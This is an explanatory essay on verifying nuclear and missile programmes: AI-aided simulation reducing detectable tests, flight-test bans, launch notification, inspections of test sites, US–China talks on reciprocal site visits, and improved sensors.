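A government can build a weapon in secret and demonstrate it afterwards, as India did in 1998 and South Africa planned to do if necessary. Such a demonstration gives outsiders almost no warning, because the government chooses the timing and will probably wait until the weapon is ready.

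Early warning comes from the tests that designers run while they are still finding faults. If AI made many of these tests unnecessary and left only the final demonstration, a country could test openly and still surprise everyone. This is more plausible for a simple nuclear bomb than for a long-range missile, whose first flights are the hardest tests to replace.

Tests also reveal little about how many weapons a country has. In *A Post-War Model for Verifying Iran's Missile Arsenal*, Freilich (2026), a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, writes that Iran appears to have made roughly 1,000 missiles in the eight months between the wars of 2025 and 2026, and that the speed of this recovery surprised the United States and Israel. A factory making copies of a working missile doesn't need new development flights, so this kind of surprise was possible long before AI.

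### Banning flights and announcing them

Wright argued for a ban on missile flight tests in 2019, when North Korea had paused its own. The country had conducted more than 80 flight tests of ten kinds of missile between 2013 and 2017, then announced in April 2018 that it would stop testing long-range ones. Wright wanted a permanent ban that also covered shorter-range missiles, engine tests and satellite launches. The main advantage of a flight-test ban is that outsiders can verify it without inspectors, using the satellites and radars they already have.

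The pause in testing did not last, and North Korea flew a new intercontinental missile in 2022. A ban on flight tests would also leave existing missiles in place. Wright didn't believe North Korea would mass-produce a missile after a single successful flight, but it seems to have done something close to that with the Nodong. Better simulation would weaken the ban further by letting a country develop a missile with fewer flights, although other governments could still verify the ban easily.

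Launch notification is a milder measure. Washington and Moscow agreed to it in 1988, and many other countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002. Freilich objects that the code is limited in scope and has no intrusive verification. Notification also adds little warning that a weapon exists, since outsiders would usually detect the flight anyway. Its main benefit is that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. When flights become rare, outsiders lose knowledge of how the missile performs. Sharing telemetry, as the United States and Russia once did, would do more to make up for that loss.

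Freilich thinks Iran's missiles would need much more than this. Inspectors of a nuclear programme can count uranium and plutonium, but missiles have no single material that can be tracked in the same way. The closest is solid rocket fuel, but its ingredients have civilian uses and are easy to store. Freilich therefore combines monitoring of tests and launches with six other measures, including inspections and controls on fuel production. Such a system could catch work that monitoring flights would miss. However, Iran has consistently rejected limits on its missiles. Freilich presents the plan as a benchmark for negotiators and expects any real agreement to fall short of it.

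### Opening the test sites

Nuclear test sites are a better place for new agreements because outsiders detect little of what happens there. In 2005, the Arms Control Association and other non-governmental experts proposed that nuclear-armed states take steps at their sites to show they were not breaking the test ban. Some governments called the proposal premature.

In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, to confirm that none had set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. This would address the main difficulty with such experiments, which is that a permitted one looks much like a forbidden one from a distance.

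Visitors could check only the experiments they were invited to, and the host government could cheat on another day. It might also worry about what foreign scientists would learn from standing near its equipment. Regular visits would still give inspectors a record of normal activity, which would help them interpret satellite pictures and tremors from the same site.

Permanent instruments can collect data whether or not observers are invited. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who gave details of the alleged Chinese test, said that in talks China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). China denies that it tested. A few nearby stations could have made the 2020 tremor much easier to interpret, so refusing them also denies China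 evidence that might clear it.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In October 2026 CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), China raised the idea first, and the talks covered visits to the US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

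The United States and China also discussed visits to test sites, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026)). The informal contacts took place mostly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Reuters could not independently verify CNN's report of the talks. A US official said Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026)).

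Visits would suit China's position better than arms reductions. China says it is unfair to ask it to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia when its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. But it takes part in talks on reducing nuclear risks, and in March 2026 it showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a retired nuclear facility in Chongqing. That tour required little of China. Access to Lop Nur or a working weapons laboratory would be far more informative and much harder for China to grant.

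American critics could object that Chinese scientists would gain more from such visits, and this has some historical basis. From 1973, Chinese scientists regularly visited US national laboratories and drew on American help while designing a large particle accelerator, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The objection is weaker now because American visitors would also have more to learn. China was a latecomer to nuclear science when those earlier visits began, but today it has some of the world's most modern nuclear research facilities, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

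The leaders have not yet publicly advanced the idea. Trump said in May that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. They agreed to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026), but announced no detailed arms-control agreement.

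### Better sensors

Governments can improve their sensors without anyone's permission. Allison and Herzog propose a joint programme of governments, inspectors and technology companies that would offer prizes for new tools and pay teams to think like a country hiding a bomb. Commercial satellites already photograph much of the world daily, and the CTBTO already uses machine learning to help tell earthquakes from explosions.

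Allison and Herzog also write that a promising algorithm for detecting secret nuclear work may wait years while officials validate it, protect commercial secrets and settle objections about sovereignty. They add that companies have less incentive to improve such tools than general-purpose AI, because few customers want them.

Detection also has to improve a lot to make up for fewer tests. If a country cuts its hard-to-see tests from twenty to three, outsiders who used to detect one test in ten would have to detect about half of them to keep the same 88 percent chance of detecting at least one. That may be realistic for an outdoor range that satellites now pass over every day, but it is much less realistic for explosives tests in an indoor chamber.

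If a country stops testing entirely, sensors that detect tests can't provide any warning. A ban on the computer modelling that replaces tests, like the one in Section T of the 2015 Iran deal, is very hard to verify.
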